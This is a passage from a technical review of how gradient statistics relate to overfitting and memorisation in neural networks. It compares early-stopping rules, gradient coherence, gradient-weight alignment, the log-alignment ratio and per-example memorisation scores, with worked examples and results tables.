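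They define "gradient variance" as the variance of the optimiser's updates. The runs they plotted used Adam, which rescales each update, so the result may not apply to raw gradients. They also found that the average update was usually far shorter than the individual ones. The variance and the mean squared length therefore followed almost the same curve, and a rule based on either would stop training at about the same point.

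Forouzesh and Thiran compared all these signals with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows the test error in per cent when each rule stopped training an AlexNet on MNIST or a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Stopping rule | MNIST | MNIST, half random labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, half random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient disparity or gradient variance | 4.84 | 16.66 | 45.95 | 71.97 |
| Evidence-based criterion | 4.84 | 24.63 | 61.76 | 73.17 |
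| Optimisation variance | 11.79 | 34.36 | 70.61 | 76.65 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 4.84 | 17.86 | 51.64 | 72.56 |
| None (training loss below 0.01) | 4.96 | 25.72 | 64.19 | 75.96 |
| Lowest error at any point | 4.84 | 13.76 | 45.54 | 59.77 |

Stopping by gradient variance did at least as well as cross-validation in all four settings, and was almost perfect on clean CIFAR-10. These conditions are unusual, though, since a ResNet18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 has an error rate below 5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, none of the rules in the table came within 12 points of the lowest error.

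Stopping early based on optimisation variance did worse than not stopping early, which contradicts the results of Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason is that Forouzesh and Thiran stopped training at the fifth increase in optimisation variance, as they did for gradient disparity, and an unsmoothed signal can increase five times through random fluctuations alone.

### Choosing the smallest gradient

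Gradient disparity stops training when gradients have moved further apart, whereas Wu and Summa look for the point where the last layer's gradient is smallest. In *No Validation, No Problem*, the first version of their work, Wu and Summa (2026) compute this gradient from a single batch, without backpropagating through the earlier layers.

In seven ImageNet classifiers, the size of this gradient had an average correlation of −0.85 with validation accuracy and 0.88 with loss over the course of training. Such correlations are expected in runs without much overfitting. Residuals shrink and accuracy rises as the network learns, so almost any measure of progress on the training set will correlate with accuracy on new images.

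Selecting a checkpoint near the end of training is a harder test because the common trend has mostly disappeared by then. Wu and Summa smoothed the gradient norm and chose the checkpoint where it was lowest over the last 80 steps. On average, this checkpoint was 4.24 percentage points less accurate than the best one in that window, a large gap for late checkpoints of one run. Tuning the smoothing and the window for each architecture reduced the gap to 1.12 points, but they describe the tuned results as an optimistic upper bound. For image diffusion models, the rule came very close to the best checkpoint, but keeping the last one was only slightly worse. They warn that the norm is unreliable for comparing different families of networks.

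If a network is memorising wrong labels, its last-layer gradient can keep shrinking while its test accuracy falls. The rule would then select one of the most overfitted checkpoints.

### Gradient size while a network overfits

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, tracked gradient norms while training a network on CIFAR-10-N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators. About 40 per cent of the labels in the label set they used were wrong. During overfitting, the gradient norm had a rank correlation of 0.90 with training accuracy but only 0.24 with validation accuracy. For the last layer alone, the correlations were 1.0 and about 0.48.

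A rank correlation of 1.0 means that the last-layer norm ordered the epochs exactly as training accuracy did. Its correlation with validation accuracy must then be the same as that of training accuracy itself. For example, if training accuracy is 50, 70 and 90 per cent at three points and validation accuracy is 60, 75 and 65 per cent, any quantity that rises steadily has a rank correlation of 1 with the former and 0.5 with the latter. The last-layer norm therefore added nothing to what training accuracy already showed about the order of the epochs. (Hölzl and colleagues give all these correlations as positive. If gradients shrink as accuracy rises, the signs should be negative, so the figures may be absolute values.)

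They also compared a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a vision transformer on ordinary CIFAR-10. Both generalised, but their average gradient norms developed differently. In the ConvNeXt, the distribution of norms was heavily skewed, with a peak of about 7,000 at epoch 12. A rule to stop training after a particular change in gradient size would therefore have affected the two successful runs differently.

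Hölzl and colleagues also tested both of Forouzesh and Thiran's stopping rules, as baselines for their own method, which uses the direction of the gradients. One rule stops training at the fifth increase in gradient disparity, and it consistently stopped too early. The other waits for five increases in a row, but in most experiments these never occurred.

### When to expect a useful signal

Label noise can help or hurt a gradient-based stopping signal, depending on what one measures. Raw gradients shrink as a network memorises wrong labels, so their size follows training accuracy, as Hölzl and colleagues found. Dividing by the spread of the losses can make the measure rise instead, as in the example with 20 per cent wrong labels. The success of rescaled gradient disparity on noisy data therefore does not contradict the failure of the plain gradient norm.

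The training setup probably better explains why gradient disparity itself failed in the later experiments. Forouzesh and Thiran mostly used plain SGD with a constant learning rate and no data augmentation, and their networks often overfitted within the first 20 epochs. Hölzl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for roughly 90 to 180 epochs, using Adam, augmentation and a falling learning rate. If the disparity fluctuates without any trend, it rises in about half of all epochs, so the fifth increase comes after about ten epochs. Measurements by Faghri and colleagues suggest that a falling learning rate can also raise gradient variance without any overfitting. Forouzesh and Thiran also found that in one network trained with Adam, the disparity began to fall after about 20 epochs while the test loss was still rising.

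These rules are better suited to small data sets. Sampling noise in the gradient is proportional to 1/N, so with few examples overfitting tends to begin early, while residuals are still large enough for the gradients to be informative. Holding out a validation set also hurts training most when data are scarce, and a small validation set gives a less reliable estimate of the test loss. On a large data set that the network sees only a few times, the test loss may never rise, in which case any stop triggered by growing variance is a false alarm. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gradient does little harm in such a run, because the best checkpoint is usually near the end.

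All stopping rules that use gradients become less informative as the residuals shrink, because the gradients shrink with them. Forouzesh and Thiran acknowledge that gradient disparity is uninformative when gradients are very small, but in their runs the training and test losses diverged long before that point. Overfitting that begins later is harder to detect. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, growing confidence can raise its test loss while its training gradients shrink towards zero, just as they would if the test loss were still falling.

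## Agreement between gradients as an alternative to their size

As a network grows more confident, its gradients shrink but don't necessarily change direction. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of overfitting by checking whether the gradients of different examples point in similar directions.

Suppose one pair of examples has gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4), and another pair has (3, 4) and (4, 3). All four gradients have length 5, so a statistic based only on length gives the same value for both pairs. The cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28 for the first pair and (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient step on the first example of either pair lowers that example's loss by about 0.25. The same step raises the other example's loss by about 0.07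 in the first pair and lowers it by about 0.24 in the second.

Gradient variance partly reflects this, since it is 16 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. But halving every gradient cuts the variance to a quarter and leaves the cosines unchanged.

### The coherent gradients hypothesis

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) uses agreement between gradients to explain why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise on real data. The average gradient is largest in directions that many examples share, so gradient descent changes the parameters most in those directions. Removing one example hardly affects these shared directions, though it can eliminate a direction that only that example supports. Steps in shared directions therefore make training stable in the sense of Hardt and colleagues, which is why the network generalises.

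Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Each example has a private input feature. In the "real" data set, all examples also share a feature that predicts the label, while in the "random" one that feature is always zero. Suppose every label is 1 and the weights start at zero. On the real data, all four examples push the shared weight up but only one pushes up each private weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. Training ends with a shared weight of 0.8 and private weights of 0.2, so the model predicts 0.8 for a new example whose private feature did not appear in training. On the random data, the private weights all reach 1, and the model predicts 0 for a new example.

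In the same model, leaving out a training example and retraining lowers the prediction for that example from 1 to 0.75 on the real data and from 1 to 0 on the random data.

### Measuring coherence on real and random data

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure gradient coherence by

α = ‖ḡ‖² / (mean of ‖gᵢ‖²).

α is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they cancel completely. For the two pairs above, it is 9/25 = 0.36 and 24.5/25 = 0.98. If m gradients are all perpendicular to each other, α is 1/m. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore report mα, which they interpret as the average number of examples that a step on one example helps, counting that example. In the linear model, mα starts at 2.5 on the real data and 1 on the random data.

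α equals 1/(1 + S), where S is the gradient noise scale, so like S it depends on the learning rate and the stage of training. It also depends on the gradients' size as well as their direction, because longer gradients count for more.

In their main experiment, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a version in which random noise replaced every image. Both networks fit their training data almost perfectly, but only the first could generalise. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured coherence (mα) on 50,000 examples. With real images, it rose to about 40 in the first few epochs and stayed around 20 while most of the learning took place. With noise images, it usually stayed below 5.

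An mα of 20 among 50,000 examples means α is only 0.0004, so even on real data the gradients of two different images are almost perpendicular on average. Slight agreement is enough because it adds up over many examples. If the parameters were independent of the examples, the share of a small step's improvement that carries over to new data would be about 1 − 1/(mα), which is 95 per cent when mα is 20 and 50 per cent when mα is 2.

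Coherence is less useful for detecting when a run begins to overfit. In both networks, mα started near 1, rose, then fell back to about 1. Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute this to optimisation rather than generalisation. An example's gradient nearly vanishes once the network has fit it. If half the gradients drop to zero and the rest stay the same, α halves whether or not the network is overfitting.

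Chatterjee and Zielinski also prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap in which each step contributes in proportion to √(2(1 − α)). They call the bound extremely loose. With an α of 0.0004, this factor is 0.02 per cent smaller than with no coherence, so the theorem does not explain the large difference between the two networks.

### Suppressing directions that few examples share

Experiments that change how networks are trained provide more direct evidence. Chatterjee trained small networks on MNIST digits in batches of 100. A modified version of SGD clipped the most extreme per-sample gradients for each parameter separately before averaging. When it clipped at least the two largest and two smallest values, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were correct. With a quarter of the labels randomised, for example, that share was 77.5 per cent, because some random labels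 are right by chance. Ordinary SGD usually memorised the incorrect labels as well.

Clipping requires per-sample gradients, which makes it impractical for large networks. Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, instead compute the average gradient of each of three small batches and take the median for each parameter. If the values are 0, 0 and 6, the average is 2 but the median is 0, so a gradient that appears in only one batch has no effect. If they are 2, 2 and 3, the median is 2, which preserves the gradient the batches share.

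Chatterjee and Zielinski applied this method to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On the original images, the gap between training and test accuracy was 43.34 percentage points with the median and 47.15 with the average. When noise replaced half the training images, the gap was 25.90 points with the median and 77.13 with the average. The network trained with the median learned the real images but not the noise, and it learned nothing when all the images were noise.

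The large reduction with half noise mostly reflects lower training accuracy. Training with the average gave nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, which implies a test accuracy of about 23 per cent. Training with the median gave just under 50 per cent, which implies at most 24 per cent on the test set. Suppressing unshared directions prevented memorisation but barely improved performance on new images at this noise level.

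Zielinski and colleagues checked that the median itself was responsible. A version that took the median of the current batch gradient and the previous two also reduced overfitting, while averaging the same three gradients gave almost the same results as ordinary SGD.

These experiments do not fully separate agreement from size. An extreme value may come from an example whose gradient points in an unusual direction, or just from one with a large residual. In another test, Chatterjee and Zielinski collected images that a ResNet-50 reliably learned early and others that it learned late. The early images had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap. But when they trained a network on one image at a time, images from the two groups took about equally long to learn. The early images were therefore easier because of what they shared with other images, not because each had an unusually large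 gradient.

### Where coherence and generalisation come apart

High coherence does not rule out memorisation. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on noise images, mα peaked at 40, as it did for ResNet-50 on real images. AlexNet's peak on real images was more than twice as high, but a threshold taken from ResNet-50 would not have detected the memorisation.

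Differences between layers explain this result. On noise images, mα was close to 1 in AlexNet's first layer, where each image's gradient pointed in its own direction. Coherence was much higher in the later layers, which raised the figure for the whole network. Chatterjee and Zielinski show how this can happen with a small example. The first layer of a two-layer network memorises four random examples, so that its output already matches each label. The four gradients for the second layer then point in the same direction, so that layer's mα is 4, the maximum, while the first layer's is 1. High coherence in the last layer may therefore mean only that earlier layers have memorised the examples.

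Chatterjee and Zielinski note that a network with low coherence can still generalise if it has enough training examples or trains only briefly. Wrong labels can also be consistent with each other by chance. Zielinski and colleagues suggest that networks learn patterns from such labels and apply them to test images, which would explain why test accuracy eventually falls when labels are noisy.

The theory also predicts that the generalisation gap cannot shrink during training if the learning rate is small enough. Grokking, in which a network memorises its training set and only much later generalises, appears to contradict this. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, trained small transformers on 12 arithmetic and similar tasks. In 8 of them, validation accuracy rose from below 50 per cent to above 99 per cent after training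 accuracy had already passed 99 per cent. This does not clearly refute the theory, which concerns plain gradient descent, because they used AdamW with strong weight decay.

### Gradient-weight alignment

Comparing all pairs of gradients is computationally demanding, and Hölzl and colleagues found that the average cosine between pairs fluctuated a lot during training. They instead compare each gradient with the network's weights. The idea comes from a theoretical result that, on perfectly classifiable data, the weights eventually settle into a fixed direction and the negative gradients align with it.

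The first step is to compute an alignment score for each example, which is the cosine between its negative last-layer gradient and the last layer's weights, W. The negative gradient is the residual with its sign reversed, y − p, times the features z. If there are no bias terms, the score works out as

(correct logit − average logit) / (‖y − p‖ × ‖z‖ × ‖W‖),

where the average weights each logit by its predicted probability. The score is positive when the logit for the labelled class is above this average.

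For example, suppose a network gives three classes the logits 2, 0 and 0, with ‖z‖ = 10 and ‖W‖ = 1. The probabilities are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The score is 0.16 if the label is the first class and −0.13 if it is the second. Doubling W raises the first probability to 0.96 and cuts the size of the gradient for the first label to about a sixth, but the score for that label stays at 0.16.

The second step combines the scores into one number:

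GWA = mean score / (excess kurtosis + 1.2).

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, so a mean score of 0.1 gives a GWA of 0.083 in the first case and 0.024 in the second. Hölzl and colleagues include this correction because a few unusual examples can disproportionately influence training. However, if the scores form two clusters, their excess kurtosis can be below −1.2, which makes the denominator negative. Hölzl and colleagues acknowledge that two clusters sometimes appear late in training and are a problem for the measure.

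Computing all the scores at one moment would require an extra pass through the data. Hölzl and colleagues therefore record each example's score when it comes up in training and combine the scores at the end of the epoch. The weights change during the epoch, but the resulting curve almost exactly matched one they computed with fixed weights. They use only the last layer because including earlier layers made the signal worse.

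### Choosing a checkpoint by alignment

Hölzl and colleagues select the checkpoint with the highest GWA after the first tenth of training. They compare this with holding out 10 or 1 per cent of the training data for validation, and with two rules that need no validation set: gradient disparity and LabelWave, which tracks how predictions on the training examples change. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

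| Network and data | 10% validation | 1% validation | LabelWave | Gradient disparity | GWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.00 | 79.22 | 81.57 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | 78.31 | 78.70 | 78.37 | 77.56 | 78.93 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.02 | 74.66 | 75.70 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.02 | 67.22 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.84 | 89.25 | 89.73 |
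| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | 85.33 | 86.05 | 85.14 | 84.95 | 86.08 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.23 | 71.23 | 71.25 |

GWA did better than 10 per cent validation in seven of the eight comparisons and better than 1 per cent validation in four, though most differences were smaller than the variation between runs. GWA also had the advantage of training on all the data. When Hölzl and colleagues gave every method the same reduced training set, 10 per cent validation was better in all eight comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.35 points. GWA is a slightly worse guide than a good validation set, but close enough that the extra training data can make up for the difference.

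The ConvNeXt result on ImageNet provides little evidence about detecting overfitting. LabelWave and gradient disparity never stopped that run early, and the final network was about as accurate as the checkpoints that GWA and 10 per cent validation selected.

The previous section's run with noisy CIFAR-10 labels, where the gradient norm followed training accuracy, is a better test. While that network overfitted, GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy and only 0.56 with training accuracy. GWA peaked at about the same point as validation accuracy, while LabelWave did not detect the overfitting. Near that point, wrongly labelled images mostly had lower scores than correctly labelled ones, but both groups' scores later moved towards zero.

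GWA can still be high in a network that has only memorised. Once a network without bias terms classifies every training example correctly, the labelled class always has the highest logit, so every score is positive, even if the labels are random. When Hölzl and colleagues trained on completely random labels, GWA rose sharply as memorisation began and later declined, although accuracy on new images never exceeded chance. Their rule would have selected a checkpoint that had learned nothing useful. GWA therefore seems better at finding the best point in a run that generalises than at showing whether a run generalises.

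The rule also needs adjusting for fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network on a new task. During fine-tuning, GWA starts high and falls before it rises, so Hölzl and colleagues look for the maximum only after this initial fall.

### Influence graphs

In *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct a graph in which the edge from example i to example j is the change in loss on j caused by training on i. They estimate the edges by simulating updates on batches and relating the resulting changes in loss to the examples involved.

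For a small step, the edge from i to j is −η gᵢ·gⱼ, which is the same in both directions. *D³* (2026), which uses a similar graph of batches to schedule language models' training data, proves that the two directions differ only through curvature. The average of gᵢ·gⱼ over all pairs is ‖ḡ‖², the numerator of α. Influence graphs therefore contain much the same information as coherence, but they also show which examples help or hinder each other.

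Tai and colleagues summarise each graph by averaging the influence that examples receive. They prove that this average bounds generalisation under certain assumptions and find that it correlates strongly with test accuracy when labels are noisy. If the amount of noise differed between the networks they compared, part of this correlation is to be expected, because wrong labels reduce both agreement and accuracy. The average also depends on gradient length, since it uses dot products rather than cosines.

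A graph from one point in training may soon be out of date. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict that one example's influence on another can peak suddenly or change sign as a network moves between stages of learning, and they confirm this in a toy model.

### The log-alignment ratio

Shehper and Vaswani avoid gradients altogether. Their log-alignment ratio (LAR) measures how strongly a layer's weights W amplify its inputs X:

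LAR = logₙ [size of the outputs / (size of W × size of X)].

Here n is the number of input features, and "size" means the root mean square of the entries. If the weights and inputs are unrelated, the ratio in brackets is about √n, so the LAR is about 0.5. The LAR is higher when the inputs lie mostly in the few directions that the weights amplify most, and its maximum is 1. Shehper and Vaswani compute the LAR for the last layer of a transformer, which converts features into a score for each possible next token.

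In the grokking experiments, networks that generalised ended with a LAR above 0.65, while the others stayed at or below 0.65. If a layer with n features used k directions equally, k would be n^(2(1 − LAR)). With 128 features, a LAR of 0.5 corresponds to all 128 directions and 0.65 to about 30. This estimate closely matched the number of directions in the features at the end of training but was much too low when the networks had only memorised.

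Shehper and Vaswani also trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters, using the optimisers Adam and Muon. Each model trained on 2 billion tokens, drawn from data sets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens, so the models with the smallest sets saw the same text about ten times. Five of the ten overfitted. In the models with the most data, the LAR peaked at 0.68 to 0.69 and then fell slowly. It fell faster in the models that overfitted. Between steps 3,000 and 4,000, for example, it fell by 0.026 in the Muon model with the smallest data set and by 0.003 in the one with the largest. The difference between a model's LAR and that of the model with the most data closely followed the generalisation gap.

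That comparison requires another run that does not overfit, which a team with little data may be unable to train. Using the LAR's rate of decline requires no such run, but Shehper and Vaswani have not yet turned it into a stopping rule. In one model trained with Adam, the LAR kept falling faster than normal even though the model did not overfit within the experiment. They interpret this as a sign of approaching overfitting, but it could also be a false alarm. Absolute LAR values are also hard to compare across models, because the peak was only about 0.56 in models that used the same matrix for their first and last layers. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

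### What each method requires

Coherence is defined by per-sample gradients, but one can infer it from batch gradients, because averaging raises α by a known amount. If α is 0.0004 for single examples, it is about 0.09 for batches of 256. The other methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Per-sample gradients needed? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, α | No, if inferred from batches | Gradients for a sample of examples at each measurement |
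| Clipping extreme gradients | Yes, for every layer | Very slow; Zielinski and colleagues had to cut the batch size to 32 for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 |
| Median of three new batches | No | About 30 per cent more time |
| Median of the current and two previous batches | No | Less than 1 per cent more time |
| Gradient-weight alignment | Last layer only | About 2.5 seconds per ImageNet epoch for a small vision transformer |
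| Influence graph | No, if estimated from loss changes | Simulated updates; a full graph of 50,000 examples has about 2.5 billion edges |
| Log-alignment ratio | No gradients at all | Negligible |

For comparison with gradient-weight alignment, evaluating a 1 per cent validation set in the same ImageNet test took about 16 seconds each time.

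## What a large gradient says about an individual example

The third claim is that large gradients identify memorised examples. Rankings of finished networks and early-stopping experiments cannot settle it, because it concerns individual examples.

An example can have a large gradient because the network has not learned it yet, or because it is hard, rare or mislabelled. At the start of training, a network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so every image has a residual of about 0.95. Once the network gives typical images a probability of 0.99 for their labels, their residuals shrink to about 0.01, well below those of the exceptions. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog may get a probability of 0.5 for each, which makes its residual 0.71. The only photograph of a hairless cat in the training set can have a residual anywhere up to the maximum of 1.41, because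 there are no similar images from which the network could learn its label. A mislabelled image, such as the earlier cat labelled "dog", has a residual close to the maximum.

Someone cleaning a data set would want to correct a wrong label but keep a correctly labelled photo of a hairless cat, which may help the network with similar animals. Gradient size cannot separate the two if the network is equally wrong about both. Even an ordinary image can have a large gradient if the network's outputs on it are unusually sensitive to the weights.

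### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much an example is memorised as the probability that a network classifies it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. If networks trained with an image classify it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and networks trained without it 20 per cent of the time, its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A typical image might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the network can learn to classify it from the other images. An image that the network cannot fit even after training on it also scores close to zero, although its gradient may stay large throughout training.

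Retraining without each of the 50,000 training images in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100, each containing 70 per cent of the images. About 2,800 of these networks trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not, so the same networks can be used to score every image, with a standard error of at most about 0.02.

High scores were common, with about 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images scoring 0.3 or more. Images scoring near 1 were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so even this measure, which takes a lot of computation, does not separate rare examples from mislabelled ones.

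Memorisation can also help generalisation. Removing the ImageNet images with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image made the network much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced accuracy on the affected test images from 72 to 45 per cent. Identifying every memorised example would therefore not be enough to identify overfitting.

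Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all the data, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on the subsets. This found 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The frozen layers had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference.

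### Why the timing matters

Because a memorised example's gradient shrinks once the network fits it, the result of a measurement depends on its timing, as these made-up residuals show:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 30 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical image | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Memorised image | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 3.76 |

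The two images look the same at the beginning and end of training. A reading at epoch 10 or 30 would separate them, but the best epoch differs between examples and is hard to know in advance. The sum separates them without requiring a choice of epoch. It would also be large for an image that the network never fits, even though such an image has a memorisation score near zero, so it works best in networks that eventually fit almost everything.

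Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a 9-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Between epochs 15 and 20, as the network fitted the wrong labels, the combined gradient of the mislabelled images had about the same norm as that of the correctly labelled images, even though there were nine times as many of those. They infer that a mislabelled example's gradient is about ten times as large as a correctly labelled one's.

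That inference is uncertain because, near a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the two groups must cancel, so they have equal lengths whatever the sizes of the individual gradients. Maini and colleagues found that the two groups' gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network learned the wrong labels, and that the total was much shorter than either. Gradients of correctly labelled images may also cancel within their own group, which shortens the group's combined gradient but not the individual ones. Larger gradients for mislabelled examples are still plausible, since Jastrzębski and colleagues also found them.

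### Adding up gradients over training

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, ICLR 2026) turns the sum over training into a practical score, the cumulative sample gradient (CSG). CSG is the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the parameters, summed over training. Backpropagation only has to continue one step further, to the pixels. Each image's gradient stays separate because each image has its own pixels, whereas all images share the parameters.

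Input and parameter gradients are related through the first layer. By Goodfellow's formula, that layer's parameter gradient has length ‖x‖ × ‖δ‖, where x is the input and δ the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The input gradient has length at most ‖W‖ × ‖δ‖, where W is the layer's weights, so

input gradient ≤ ‖W‖ × (first-layer parameter gradient) / ‖x‖.

If ‖x‖ = 3, ‖δ‖ = 0.5 and ‖W‖ = 4, the parameter gradient has norm ‖δ‖‖x‖ = 1.5 and the input gradient has norm at most ‖W‖‖δ‖ = 2. Larger weights therefore allow a larger input gradient.

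The theory connects CSG to learning time, which is how long an example's expected squared input gradient takes to fall below a threshold. An online summary of *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* describes two theorems showing that, up to constants, CSG is at most proportional to the learning time and to the memorisation score. These upper bounds are more useful than those on the generalisation gap because the gradient is the smaller quantity here, so a sufficiently large CSG implies a high memorisation score. A small CSG doesn't show whether the score is high or low. The proofs assume a bounded loss, which cross-entropy is not, and a training algorithm that is stable in the sense of Hardt and colleagues.

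The same group had already proposed a simpler score that needs no gradients. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up each example's loss over training. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, average over epochs how sharply the loss curves around each input. The online summary compares how well these scores correlate with Feldman and Zhang's:

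| Score | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Correlation, ImageNet | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss, full training | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Cumulative loss, stopped early | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Cumulative sample gradient | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Average input curvature | 0.49 | 0.33 | 14 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that a straight-line fit to CSG accounts for about half of the variation in memorisation scores, and 0.52 means about a quarter. That is a good result for a score that takes so little compute. Ravikumar and colleagues report that cumulative loss is 10,000 times faster to compute than memorisation scores obtained by retraining. CSG is up to ten times faster again, which makes it up to 100,000 times faster than retraining.

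But adding up losses gives a higher correlation than using the gradient with the same compute, and the further reduction in compute comes from stopping the run early. The gradient is slightly better at finding wrong labels. With 30 per cent of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, CSG ranked a mislabelled example above a correct one 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.0 per cent for cumulative loss over the full run and 84.7 per cent for cumulative loss when the run stops early.

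The rule for stopping early also bears on whether gradients can show when a network begins to overfit. Ravikumar and colleagues found that input gradients rise and then fall during training, and that the length of the weight vector follows a similar path. They stop training when the weight vector is longest, which requires no validation set. According to the summary of *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, this point matches the first minimum of the validation loss. However, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 63.1 per cent at that point and 74.9 per cent at the end of training. Stopping there made it much harder for an attacker to tell which images the network had trained on, but it was far too early if the main goal was accuracy.

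### Gradient norms early in training

Paul and colleagues designed the GraNd score to find training examples that a network doesn't need. The score is an example's gradient norm at a chosen point early in training, averaged over ten runs. Leaving an example with gradient g out of a step changes that step's effect on another example's loss by η|g·g′|, where g′ is the other example's gradient. This change is at most η‖g‖‖g′‖, so an example with a small gradient cannot have much influence. An example with a large gradient may also have little influence if g and g′ are nearly perpendicular.

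They mostly used a simpler score, called EL2N, which is the length of the residual alone. After discarding the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores at epoch 20, they could train new networks without losing any test accuracy. On CIFAR-100 they could discard a quarter of the images and lose at most about 1 per cent in accuracy. The scores also worked when one type of network computed them and another trained on the remaining images, which suggests that they measure something about the data.

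The images with the very highest scores were often not worth keeping. When Paul and colleagues kept only 40 per cent of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when they randomised 10 per cent of the labels. Many of these images were mislabelled, blurred or taken from odd angles. But removing all examples with large gradients would also remove those that contribute most to accuracy, so the useful images are those that score above the easy ones and below the very highest.

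They also tested scores that ignored the label, including two based only on the sensitivity of the outputs. None was significantly better than choosing images at random, so the information came from how wrong the network was about the label, which the loss also reflects.

In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, neither GraNd nor EL2N correlated with memorisation scores. This is hard to reconcile with CSG's correlation of 0.72. CSG covers much of training, while GraNd and EL2N each use a single early point, when many examples have high scores only because the network has not learned them yet. The networks and the type of gradient also differed, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

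In the original 2021 version of the work, Paul and colleagues also reported that GraNd scores from untrained networks could select a good training subset. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this. In his experiments on CIFAR-10, scores from untrained networks did no better than random selection, and in one implementation they did worse. The scores correlated closely with the norm of the input vector. An untrained network is about equally wrong on every image, so in a linear classifier, for example, doubling an image's pixel values roughly doubles its gradient, whatever the image shows.

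The cause was a software bug that loaded the latest saved version of the network instead of the version from step 0, so the "untrained" networks had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have since withdrawn the result. Kirsch confirmed that GraNd does work at epoch 20, with results similar to those first reported for untrained networks. The meaning of a gradient norm therefore depends heavily on when in training one measures it.

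### Variance of an example's gradient across checkpoints

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) define the variance-of-gradients score (VoG) in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*. For each image, they compute the gradient of its class score, the logit, with respect to each pixel at several checkpoints. They measure how much each pixel's gradient varies between checkpoints, average over the pixels, and compare the result with those of other images in the same class. VoG is therefore a different quantity from the gradient variance tr Σ.

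The score uses the gradient of the logit instead of the loss, which removes the residual, so it does not vanish just because the network has fitted the image. It depends on how much each pixel's gradient changes between checkpoints, so a pixel whose gradient is 5 at every checkpoint adds nothing, while one whose gradient goes from 0 to 1 to 2 does. An image that stays difficult in the same way throughout training could therefore get a low score.

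The relationship between variance of gradients (VoG) and error rate reverses during training. Agarwal and colleagues grouped test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by their VoG scores. Images with high scores had lower error rates than the others when the scores came from checkpoints in the first three epochs, but higher error rates when they came from the last three. Early in training, the network's response changes most for the easy images it is learning, and later it changes most for the difficult ones.

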